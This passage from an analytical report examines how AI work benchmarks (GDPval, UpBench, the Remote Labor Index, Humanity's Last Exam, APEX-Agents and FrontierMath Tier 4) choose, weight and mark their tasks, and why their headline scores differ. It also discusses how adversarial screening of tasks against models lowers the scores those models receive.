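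Work that loses to the human version can still be usable. When other experts reviewed some of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and 23% as better than the human version after all. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If those losses were typical, about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use, and the headline figure could have been 82% for usable output instead of 38.8%. Like the Remote Labor Index, GDPval counts acceptable work as a failure if it is worse than the professional's.

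### Every occupation counts equally

Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so each has a weight of 1/44, or 2.3%. General and operations managers earn 16% of the wages in the 44 occupations, and concierges earn 0.06%. The five occupations in the information sector, which include journalists and film editors, supply 11% of the tasks but account for 1.2% of the wages.

The success rates differ just as widely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* lists rates for Claude Opus 4.1 of 76% for shipping, receiving and inventory clerks and 2% for audio and video technicians. The two rates average 39% with equal weights. Patwardhan and colleagues report total wages of $38.5 billion for the clerks and $4.3 billion for the technicians, and weighting by wages raises the average to 69%. If technicians earn more per person than clerks, weighting by employment would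 raise it further, because the clerks' share of workers would be larger than their share of wages.

Weighting by total wages and weighting by employment can also produce quite different averages. Industrial engineers, for whom Claude's rate was 17%, earn $37.8 billion in total, almost the same as the clerks, so the average for the two occupations is about 47% whether they count equally or by wages. But if an engineer earns twice as much as a clerk, there are about two clerks for every engineer, and the employment-weighted average is 57%.

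These rates rest on only five public tasks per occupation, so they are too rough for serious estimates. The technicians' 2% may also be partly due to the software, because Claude could not take audio or video files directly. Reweighting the whole benchmark would require all 44 rates, which the paper shows in a chart, and employment figures for each occupation.

The mix of file types matters too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain text but 45% to 50% on spreadsheets, presentations and other formats. The site suggests that attractive layouts may have swayed the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues note that text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone. Either way, more plain-text tasks would probably have lowered Claude's score.

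Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject GDP as a basis for choosing tasks. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields where the most capable models pay off, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They chose tasks from those fields and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark. Both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work, but GDPval's task pool is based on where Americans earn their wages now rather than where AI is expected to earn money.

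### From 38.8% to 84.9%

| Date | Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The latest rates comparing models with human experts are from April 2026, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GPT-5.5 Pro, a version meant for harder work, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard version's 84.9%. Chance could explain that difference, since the Wilson interval around 84.9% for 220 tasks runs from about 80% to 89%. The interval also includes Opus 4.7's score. The rise from 38.8% to 84.9% is too large to be due to chance.

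A model's GDPval score also depends on whether ties count. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 60% on wins alone and 74% with ties included.

Most of the increase probably reflects better models, but other things may have contributed. In 2025, prompting GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors raised its win rate by five percentage points. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve on GDPval, and it did. All developers have had access to the public tasks since September 2025. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the tasks now assume a date in the past. One task is to write an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once the results are online.

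After April, OpenAI moved away from the win-or-tie rate. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave scores from GDPval-AA, another company's version of the test. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval entry, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted. OpenAI may have made these changes partly because several models score above 80% on the benchmark, which leaves little room to separate them.

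### A ranking without a success rate

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA on OpenAI's public tasks, but it compares models only with each other. It converts the preferences into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for model A over model B is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, which means that a judge should prefer its work to the DeepSeek model's about 82% of the time. The next two models were within ten points of it, much less than the margin of error of about 26.

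The 82% is not a success rate, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 200 points to every model's rating would leave it unchanged. The ratings would also be the same whether all the models were better than the human experts or all were worse. The comparisons would have to include the experts' own deliverables to show which is true.

The design of GDPval-AA suits an automated judge because the benchmark only ranks models. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis was using Gemini 3 Pro to compare the submissions. The Center for AI Safety had found that its own AI judge accepted far too much work but ranked models fairly well.

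### How OpenAI and the press described the results

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), calls GDPval "an early step." It acknowledges that models get one attempt, with no client feedback and little ambiguity to resolve, and that a written list of tasks would leave out part of what most jobs involve. The paper goes further and warns against using the results to make premature claims about job replacement.

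The main claims in OpenAI's announcement are broader. OpenAI describes the best models as "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts", without repeating there that the tasks were self-contained and precisely specified. It also says that models can complete the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, then explains that this leaves out human oversight and corrections. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the time an expert would spend reviewing GPT-5's work, trying again and doing the failed tasks by hand, the process was only 1.4 times faster and 1.6 times cheaper than working without AI.

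News reports drew opposite conclusions from the same scores. Axios ran the headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) above the 47.6% figure, even though graders had preferred the human's work more than half the time. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, stressed that human work still came out ahead. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten experts 70.9% of the time on "a wide range of difficult professional tasks". This model was ahead of the experts on the benchmark, but the sentence did not mention that every task came with complete instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement described the test more precisely as "well-specified knowledge work across 44 occupations".

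## Simple freelance jobs: UpBench, and the same models on three task pools

Upwork, the marketplace where the Remote Labor Index team recruited its freelancers, published its own test of AI agents, UpBench, in November 2025. UpBench consists of 322 simple jobs that clients had posted on the site and freelancers had completed. Upwork presents the results to the public as the Human+Agent Productivity Index. The main measure is the completion rate, the share of jobs on which the AI's work passes every critical and important item on a checklist. On the first attempt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5 19.6%.

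GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also tested in the first rounds of the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. Their results show how much a model's score can change from one collection of paid work to another, although the tools and the marking also differed.

### Choosing jobs that agents might manage

Yi and colleagues started with completed jobs that had a fixed price and a single milestone, so the client paid once for the whole job. They left out hourly contracts, where the scope is often unclear. Freelancers from the relevant field then checked that each job post and its attachments contained everything needed to do the work and nothing that identified the client. A second freelancer confirmed each choice. For an earlier version of the dataset, described by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues in *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, software also assessed whether each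 job was feasible.

A job can pass all these checks and still be very difficult, so Upwork also restricted the pool to simple work, saying it wanted to give agents "a fair chance". It reports that 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200. Rabinovich (2025), in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*, adds that virtually all of them cost under $500 and that such jobs make up less than 6% of the money clients spend on the platform. Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that his team doubted agents could "even scratch the surface" of more valuable work.

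The 6% is a share of spending, and the share of jobs could be much larger. If simple jobs cost $100 on average and the others $1,000, the simple ones would account for 6% of spending but 39% of jobs.

The Remote Labor Index had dropped most writing work because AI could already do much of it, whereas Upwork dropped complex work because AI couldn't do it. This suited Upwork's aim of measuring how much human feedback helps, because the test would have shown little if agents had failed nearly everything both with and without feedback.

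UpBench also covers only eight of Upwork's 12 main categories, leaving out design and creative work, customer service, IT and networking, and law. Video, graphic design and audio, three of the largest groups in the Remote Labor Index, belong to the design and creative category.

### Marking by checklist

For each job, a freelancer from the field wrote five to 20 criteria and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall. Each criterion had to be objective and take no more than a minute or two to check. Freelancers then marked the AI's work against these criteria.

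One sample job on Upwork's website shows the weakness of this method. The client wanted a web page about airport parking translated into Italian. The checklist has seven criteria, all critical or important, including the hyperlinks, the PDF format and a length of 1,675 words. None concerns the quality of the Italian, so a clumsy translation could pass, and a fluent one would fail if it was submitted as a Word file.

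Rabinovich acknowledges that the index ignores tone and style, and that a completed job may not match the quality of the original freelancer's work. VentureBeat quotes a similar warning from Upwork's research, that completion rates do not show whether an agent "would be paid in a real marketplace setting".

The completion rate is also sensitive to small differences in reliability, because an agent fails a job if it misses one required criterion. If a job has eight required criteria and an agent passes each with probability $q$, independently of the others, it completes the job with probability $q^8$, which is about 20% for $q = 0.82$ and 39% for $q = 0.89$. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows how Claude could complete twice as many jobs as GPT-5 while being only slightly better at each criterion.

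It is unclear whether a job must meet the optional criteria to count as complete. Yi and colleagues ignore them, but Upwork's website defines completion as meeting all the criteria. It is also unclear how often two markers would agree, because the paper, unlike those on the other two tests, includes no measure of this.

### Upwork's interest in the result

Seven Upwork employees wrote the UpBench paper, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that agents need human help. Upwork (2026) reported revenue of $186 million on $914 million of work in the third quarter of that year. VentureBeat reported that the company's chief financial officer said in October 2025 that AI had been "a huge overhang for our valuation" because investors believed it would take freelancers' work. Upwork is also developing Uma, an AI system that assigns work to people and agents. Rabinovich writes that the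 results validate the company's "core thesis" that the future of work is humans and AI working together.

This doesn't make the figures wrong. The choice of simple jobs favoured the agents, but other choices probably held them back. The agents could read text attachments and save files but had no web access. Yi and colleagues call them minimal and describe the results as conservative estimates. A weak agent leaves more mistakes for a human expert to correct, so using minimal agents may also have made feedback look more valuable.

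The 6% figure may also be out of date. In August 2026, StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* reported that Upwork's management blamed falling client activity partly on AI automation of simpler work. The company has since described a continuing shift towards larger and more complex projects. If clients now give simple jobs directly to AI, those jobs will make up a smaller share of the marketplace than when Upwork built the test.

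### What "up to 70%" means

When an agent failed a job, a freelancer could explain which criteria it had missed and let it try again. Upwork advertises that this collaboration raised completion rates by "up to 70%". That figure is the relative gain for GPT-5, whose completion rate rose 14 percentage points, from 19.6% to 33.5%.

| Model | First attempt | After feedback | Gain in points | Relative gain | Retried jobs rescued |
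|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% | 19% |

If a model passes $A$ jobs at first and another $B$ after feedback, its relative gain is $B/A$. A poor first attempt raises this figure by making $A$ smaller. GPT-5 passed 63 jobs and then 45 more, a gain of 71%. Claude passed 128 and then 37 more, a gain of only 29%. But 23% of Claude's retried jobs passed, compared with 19% of GPT-5's.

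The published rates imply that GPT-5 retried only about 237 of its 259 failed jobs. The paper counts the rest as failures, so the rate after feedback is a lower bound. If GPT-5 had also passed 19% of the jobs it didn't retry, that rate would have been about 35%.

Expert review takes significant time for jobs that pay this little. VentureBeat reports an average of 20 minutes per review, so 237 reviews take 79 hours, or about an hour and three-quarters for each of the 45 extra completions.

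Some of the gain may come from luck rather than feedback, because models give different answers when they repeat a task. If GPT-5 would have passed 10% of its retried jobs without feedback, that would account for 24 of the 45. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run second attempts without feedback, and so cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of a second attempt.

### How the mix of jobs affects the score

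The completion rates on first attempts varied widely between categories.

| Category | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software development | 19 | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| Data science and analytics | 14 | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Engineering and architecture | 91 | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Writing | 43 | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32% | 17% | 7% |
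| Accounting and consulting | 51 | 31% | 15% | 21% |
| Admin support | 33 | 21% | 6% | 6% |
| Translation | 12 | 17% | 25% | 8% |

The job counts for software and admin support are inferred from the percentages and the total of 322. Multiplying each category's completion rate by its job count gives Claude about 139 completed jobs, or 43%, but its published rate is 39.8%, or 128 jobs. The same calculation also gives higher rates than the published ones for Gemini (23% instead of 19.9%) and GPT-5 (21% instead of 19.6%). Yi and colleagues do not explain the difference. They mention an earlier release of the results, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions of the data. The category rates are therefore better for showing how the mix of jobs affects the overall score than for calculating precise scores.

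Claude completed about 59% of the 124 software, data and engineering jobs, but only 20% of the 45 translation and admin jobs. At those rates, a client whose work was four-fifths technical and one-fifth translation and admin could expect a completion rate of 51%, while a client with the reverse mix could expect 28%. Neither client could get these estimates from the published 39.8%, which reflects a pool with 91 engineering jobs and only 12 translations.

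The mix of jobs can also change which model looks better. Gemini and GPT-5 finished one job apart overall, but Gemini did better in sales and marketing and GPT-5 did better in writing. A pool with more marketing jobs would have put Gemini clearly ahead, and one with more writing jobs would have favoured GPT-5. But these gaps are only about six marketing jobs and four writing jobs, so they could be due to chance. In a small category, a few jobs can also change the percentage a lot. Claude's completion rate in data science rose from 64% to 93% after feedback, an increase of four jobs.

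Claude completed only about half of UpBench's writing jobs, and GPT-5 completed 14%, although Mazeika and colleagues left most writing out of the Remote Labor Index because they thought AI could already do much of it. Rabinovich seems to share their view. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, he has described low-level work such as writing summaries as already completely automated. If writing had made up 10% of the Remote Labor Index and GPT-5 had passed 14% of it, GPT-5's score would have risen from 1.7% to 2.9%. This is a rough estimate, because the two tests mark work differently.

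People Managing People argues from the low scores in admin support that work can be simple to describe without being simple to verify. The agents' lack of web access may also explain the scores. Most admin jobs in UpBench involve data entry or transcription, and lead generation dominates the sales and marketing jobs. One sample job was to find the names, email addresses and LinkedIn pages of marketing staff at American app companies. An agent can't reliably find these details without the web, however capable its model is, and the agent failed this job both alone and with an expert's help. A low success rate in a category can therefore reflect missing tools as well as a weakness in the model.

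### Two models on three tests

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored very differently on the three tests. Gemini's GDPval score is less widely reported than GPT-5's, but TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* puts GPT-5 second with 38.8% and GPT-4o last with 12.4%, so Gemini's must fall between those two. No single Claude model appeared in the first round of all three tests.

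| | Remote Labor Index | UpBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 19.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 19.9% | Between 12.4% and 38.8% |
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects, many in design and multimedia | 322 simple freelance jobs, none from the design category | 220 office tasks that professionals wrote for the test |
| Price or value | Median of $200 | 90% between $10 and $200 | Median of about $175, estimated from wages |
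| Tools | Command line, with image, speech and video generators | Text attachments and file storage, no web access | Web search and code tools for GPT-5; Google's own app for Gemini |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's work and acceptable to a client | Passes every critical and important criterion | At least as good as the expert's work |

GPT-5's highest score is 23 times its lowest, even though all three tests measure paid or economically valuable work. The scores can't all be estimates of one quantity, such as the share of remote work GPT-5 can do. The obvious explanation is that some pools contain easier tasks than others, and Rabinovich says his agents did better because the jobs were simple.

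The simplicity of UpBench's jobs could explain why models score higher on it than on the Remote Labor Index, but not why they score higher still on GDPval. Upwork chose the UpBench jobs for their low complexity, while the public GDPval tasks take an expert a median of five hours, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. Yet GPT-5 scored only half as much on UpBench as on GDPval. The type of work may matter more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas many projects in the Remote Labor Index require video, audio or 3D models, which AI handled badly in 2025.

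### Could the tools explain the gaps?

Differences in tools probably don't explain why GPT-5 did so much better on UpBench than on the Remote Labor Index, because it had fewer tools on UpBench. Web access would most likely have raised its UpBench score and widened the gap. But more tools don't always help, since GPT-5 did worse on the Remote Labor Index with a graphical desktop than with typed commands. In the procedure Yi and colleagues set out, UpBench agents also receive the checklist along with the job, an advantage the original freelancers didn't have.

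Tools are a more plausible explanation for the gap between UpBench and GDPval, where GPT-5 could search the web and run code. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 points, and that better instructions for checking its work raised it by five. If UpBench's agents had neither benefit, that could explain up to 11 of the 19 points between the two scores. This assumes that the gains add together and would be equally large on UpBench, and nobody has tested either assumption. The effect of web access is also unknown.

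The software may also have affected Gemini's results. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Gemini through Google's own app because the developer interface handled files poorly. Even so, experts mentioned missing files in their comments on 7.8% of Gemini's submissions, compared with 1.4% of GPT-5's. The files may have been missing because the model didn't produce them or because the app didn't deliver them.

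### Could the marking explain them?

A checklist can be more lenient than an overall judgement, which is why Mazeika and colleagues gave up detailed checklists. If UpBench's markers had compared each submission with the freelancer's work, some of the 63 jobs that GPT-5 completed would probably have failed. But a checklist can also be stricter, because an UpBench job could fail over one missed item, whereas the Remote Labor Index graders could forgive small omissions. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without marking the same submissions both ways.

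On GDPval, counting all usable work as a success would raise GPT-5's score from 38.8% to an estimated 82%. Changing the standard would thus raise the score by 43 points on the same tasks, more than the 37-point difference between GPT-5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

Those two tests have similar standards, however, since both require work at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client find the work acceptable, but most work that beats an expert's would meet that requirement too. The difference in standards therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the two tests.

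Grading errors could explain some of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. If a model's work were worse than the human's on every task and graders wrongly preferred it 10% of the time, the model would score 10% on GDPval, which counts every comparison. The Remote Labor Index uses a majority vote of three graders, which would reduce the score to 2.8% if their errors were independent, and the researchers' review of every success should remove most of the remaining errors. Grading errors therefore tend to raise weak models' scores more on GDPval, though a 10% error rate would not be enough to produce GPT-5's 38.8%.

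The choice of tasks is probably the main reason GPT-5 scored so much lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. The case for this explanation is weaker with UpBench, because its marking differs from that of both other tests and its agents had far fewer tools.

### Why the gap cannot be divided up

To measure how much of a gap comes from the tasks, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. Let $S(\text{tasks}, \text{tools}, \text{marking})$ be GPT-5's score under a given combination, with $R$ for the Remote Labor Index's version of each and $U$ for UpBench's. The gap of 17.9 points between the two tests is then

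$$\begin{aligned} S(U,U,U) - S(R,R,R) ={}& [S(U,R,R) - S(R,R,R)] \\ &+ [S(U,U,R) - S(U,R,R)] \\ &+ [S(U,U,U) - S(U,U,R)] \end{aligned}$$

The three brackets give the effects of changing the tasks, then the tools, then the marking. Only $S(R,R,R) = 1.7\%$ and $S(U,U,U) = 19.6\%$ are known. The two intermediate scores cancel when the brackets are added, so very different values for them fit the published results equally well.

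| Invented intermediate scores | Effect of tasks | Effect of tools | Effect of marking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S(U,R,R) = 10\%$, $S(U,U,R) = 6\%$ | +8.3 | −4.0 | +13.6 | 17.9 |
| $S(U,R,R) = 25\%$, $S(U,U,R) = 15\%$ | +23.3 | −10.0 | +4.6 | 17.9 |

The marking accounts for most of the gap in the first case, and the tasks do in the second. The answer could also depend on the order of the changes, because the effect of the tools depends on the pool of tasks. Web access, for example, matters a great deal for finding email addresses but very little for editing an audio file.

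Upwork could find one of the missing scores, $S(U,U,R)$, without rerunning any agents. It keeps the agents' submissions, and freelancers completed all 322 jobs for paying clients. If the freelancers' work is still available and they and their clients agree to its use, graders could compare it with GPT-5's submissions under the Remote Labor Index's rules. The result would show how much of GPT-5's 19.6% depends on the checklist.

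## Tests whose tasks were chosen because models fail them

The Remote Labor Index dropped whole categories of writing that models could already do. Several other well-known tests selected individual tasks by trying drafts on leading models, then discarding or rewriting the ones the models could do. This procedure lowers scores, and readers who don't know about it can easily mistake the results for failure rates across a whole subject or profession.

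### How Humanity's Last Exam got its questions

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, nine months before the Remote Labor Index. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, with short or multiple-choice answers. One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in hummingbirds, and another is which syllables are closed in a verse of a Hebrew psalm.

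Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly academics, wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Each question first went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to two other versions of o1. If a question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, because it might have guessed.

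The contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. They could adjust a question and try again, so some attempts were probably revised versions of earlier ones. Two rounds of expert review then reduced the 13,000 to a public set of 2,700 and a separate private set, according to Scale AI's official leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers later removed questions that contained errors or that a simple web search could answer, added some from a reserve, and finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

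When the exam launched, the top score was 8.3%, by OpenAI's o1, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Phan and colleagues later reported scores from 2.7% (GPT-4o) to 13.4% (o3-mini, which OpenAI released after the exam) on the final 2,500 questions. They acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design".

### What screening does to a score

A hypothetical pool of tasks shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 70% of the tasks are easy and 30% are hard, and a model passes the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. The model scores 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. The benchmark's builder then runs the model once on every task and keeps only the tasks it fails.

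| | Share of original pool | Chance of failing | Still in the pool | Share of screened pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 70% | 10% | 7% | 21% |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 90% | 27% | 79% |
| Total | 100% | | 34% | 100% |

A second model has the same success rates as the first on both kinds of task, and its errors are independent of the first model's. Screening alone lowers its score from 66% on the original pool to about 26% on the screened pool.

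For any pool, let $p$ be the model's chance of passing a task, with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the tasks. A task stays in the pool with probability $1-p$, so the second model's expected score is

$$R_{\text{screened}} = \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{\text{average of } (1-p)} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.66 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.134, which gives 0.26 again. If every task were equally difficult, the variance would be zero and screening would leave the score unchanged. The more a pool mixes easy and hard tasks, the more screening lowers the score.

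Screening against several models lowers the score further. If a test keeps only the tasks that two models of this kind both fail, a third scores 12% on them. With four screening models, the score is almost exactly 10%, the success rate on the hard tasks alone. Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions against at least four models.

### Why the screening models come out worse

The 26% is the score of a model that took no part in the screening. The screening model is equally capable but would score lower on the same tasks, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose that when it retries a task, it repeats its earlier result 80% of the time and makes a fresh attempt the other 20%. It has failed every task in the screened pool once, so it can pass only on a fresh attempt and scores 0.2 × 26%, or about 5%, a fifth of the other model's score.

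The scores that Phan and colleagues reported on the final questions fit this pattern only in part.

| Model | Used for screening | Score on the final questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
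| o3-mini | No | 13.4% (text-only questions) |

Models that the researchers had not used for screening got the two highest scores, but also the second lowest. The results by subject also suggest that screening only partly explains o3-mini's lead over o1. On text-only questions, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics against o1's 7.4%, but in the humanities it scored 5.2% against 8.8%. Not being used for screening should have helped o3-mini in every subject, so its lead in mathematics probably also reflects real skill.

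GPT-4o's score of 2.7% is a clearer sign of selection. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options. Guessing at random among five options on these questions and leaving the rest blank would earn 4.8%. A model can score lower than random guessing if questions were included because it picked the wrong option.

### Faulty questions pass the screen

Keeping only the questions that a model fails also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and a model gets 66% of the others right. After one round of screening, the faulty questions make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.34), or 13% of the pool.

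Expert review should catch some of these errors, but reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After further audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answers to 15.4% of the public questions, and to about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the official answer is wrong, but a model that was always right might still score well below 100%.

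### From 8.3% to 65%

Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI's deep research, an agent that can spend up to 30 minutes on a question, scored 26.6%. That is a percentage of a few thousand questions that earlier models had failed. These questions are a very unrepresentative sample of human knowledge, so the score doesn't support Fortune's (2025) suggestion that AI might be over a quarter of the way to surpassing everything humans know.

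Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. This was slightly early, as Live Science reported a record of 48.4% in February 2026, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In September, OpenAI listed 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. Some of the early rise would have happened without any progress, because newer models had not been used to screen the questions. That can't explain a score of 65%, although tools may account for some of it.

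Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, explain that the questions are deliberately extreme, but many readers will see only the headline. The organisers had removed the questions that most models could answer, so a score of 48% doesn't mean what it would on an ordinary exam, where it might well be a fail.

Comparisons between models and people have a similar problem. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. Each question was written by an expert who thought they knew the answer, and no human had to fail it before it could go into the test.

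### APEX-Agents and the professions

APEX-Agents, released by Mercor in January 2026, has 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. To create them, teams of professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). Each project produced a collection of emails, spreadsheets and reports, averaging 166 files. The professionals then wrote tasks that an agent could do only by using those files, such as working out a company's price-earnings ratio from a valuation model. An AI judge marks the result against a checklist, and the agent must meet every criterion to pass.

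While writing a task, the professionals could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro handled it and "adversarially iterate". Brand and Burnham describe this stage as refining the tasks with language models to make them harder, and say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from actual work. The procedure was looser than the screen for Humanity's Last Exam, because a task could be included even if models solved it.

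The three models available to the writers all scored about 18%. Two models the writers didn't have scored higher. Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model than Gemini 3 Pro, came first with 24.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%. Choosing tasks that the writers' models failed would produce this pattern, but other differences may also explain it. Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as Pro, and GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5. Grok 4 doesn't fit the pattern, since it wasn't among the writers' models either and scored only 15.2%.

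Vidgen and colleagues also ran every model eight times on each task, which shows how often failures repeat. If Gemini 3 Flash had an independent 24% chance of passing on every attempt, it would have passed 89% of the tasks at least once, but it passed only 36.7%. The gap is partly due to some tasks being hard for every model. It also means that when one of these models has failed a task once, it is likely to fail it again.

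By February 2026 the top score was 30%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. This doesn't mean that AI could do 30% of a banker's, consultant's or lawyer's work, and it wouldn't mean that even without the adversarial revisions. The 227 professionals surveyed by Vidgen and colleagues spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs, and much of the rest on meetings, messages and administration. The tasks don't match the core activities closely either. Consultants spend 15% of their core time preparing and giving presentations, but only six of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit one.

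The 30% figure is also not a good guide to what current models can do. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) points out that the public leaderboard now uses maximum reasoning effort and newer versions of the tools, so its latest scores are not directly comparable with the early ones.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the hardest part of the set as it was when that part launched in July 2025, with 50 problems, 48 of them private.

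Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a weekend meeting to strengthen their problems against "current AI problem-solving strategies". The organisers wanted problems that would challenge mathematicians and that AI couldn't solve. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that mathematicians earned $7,500 for each problem they wrote that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. Ken Ono, one of the leaders, tried what he considered a good PhD-level problem, one that experts would recognise as open. The model solved it in about ten minutes. A problem like that earned no reward, so such successes are largely missing from the published score. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that o4-mini couldn't solve.

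At launch, the best score was 6.3% and most leading models scored 0%, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). The best score came from o4-mini, which solved three of 48 problems (Wilson interval 2% to 17%), even though the authors had been paid to write problems it would fail. The model used to screen problems therefore does not always score below other models.

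Later models improved quickly. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems in a revised version of the test. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Astra soon solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

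The revision accounts for some of the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 12 of the 50 problems were corrected and seven removed in June 2026. If models could never have received credit for those 19, the highest possible score on the original version was 62%. But the three problems that o4-mini solved would still have been only about 10% of the other 31, so most of the rise to 97.6% reflects better models.

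OpenAI's connection with the test probably doesn't explain the rise either. The company funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. Anthropic had no such access, and its Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised version.

In July 2025, the 6.3% result showed that mathematicians could still write problems with checkable answers that the best models nearly always failed. It did not measure how much mathematics AI could do, since o4-mini had already solved around 20% of the easier tiers and surprised specialists with its work on their own questions. It also did not show how long models would keep failing the problems. An author who makes a problem harder only until a model fails may leave it only slightly too hard for that model, so a modest improvement is enough to solve it. A pool with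 many such problems can go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in a short time, as Tier 4 did in 14 months.

### The case for hard pools

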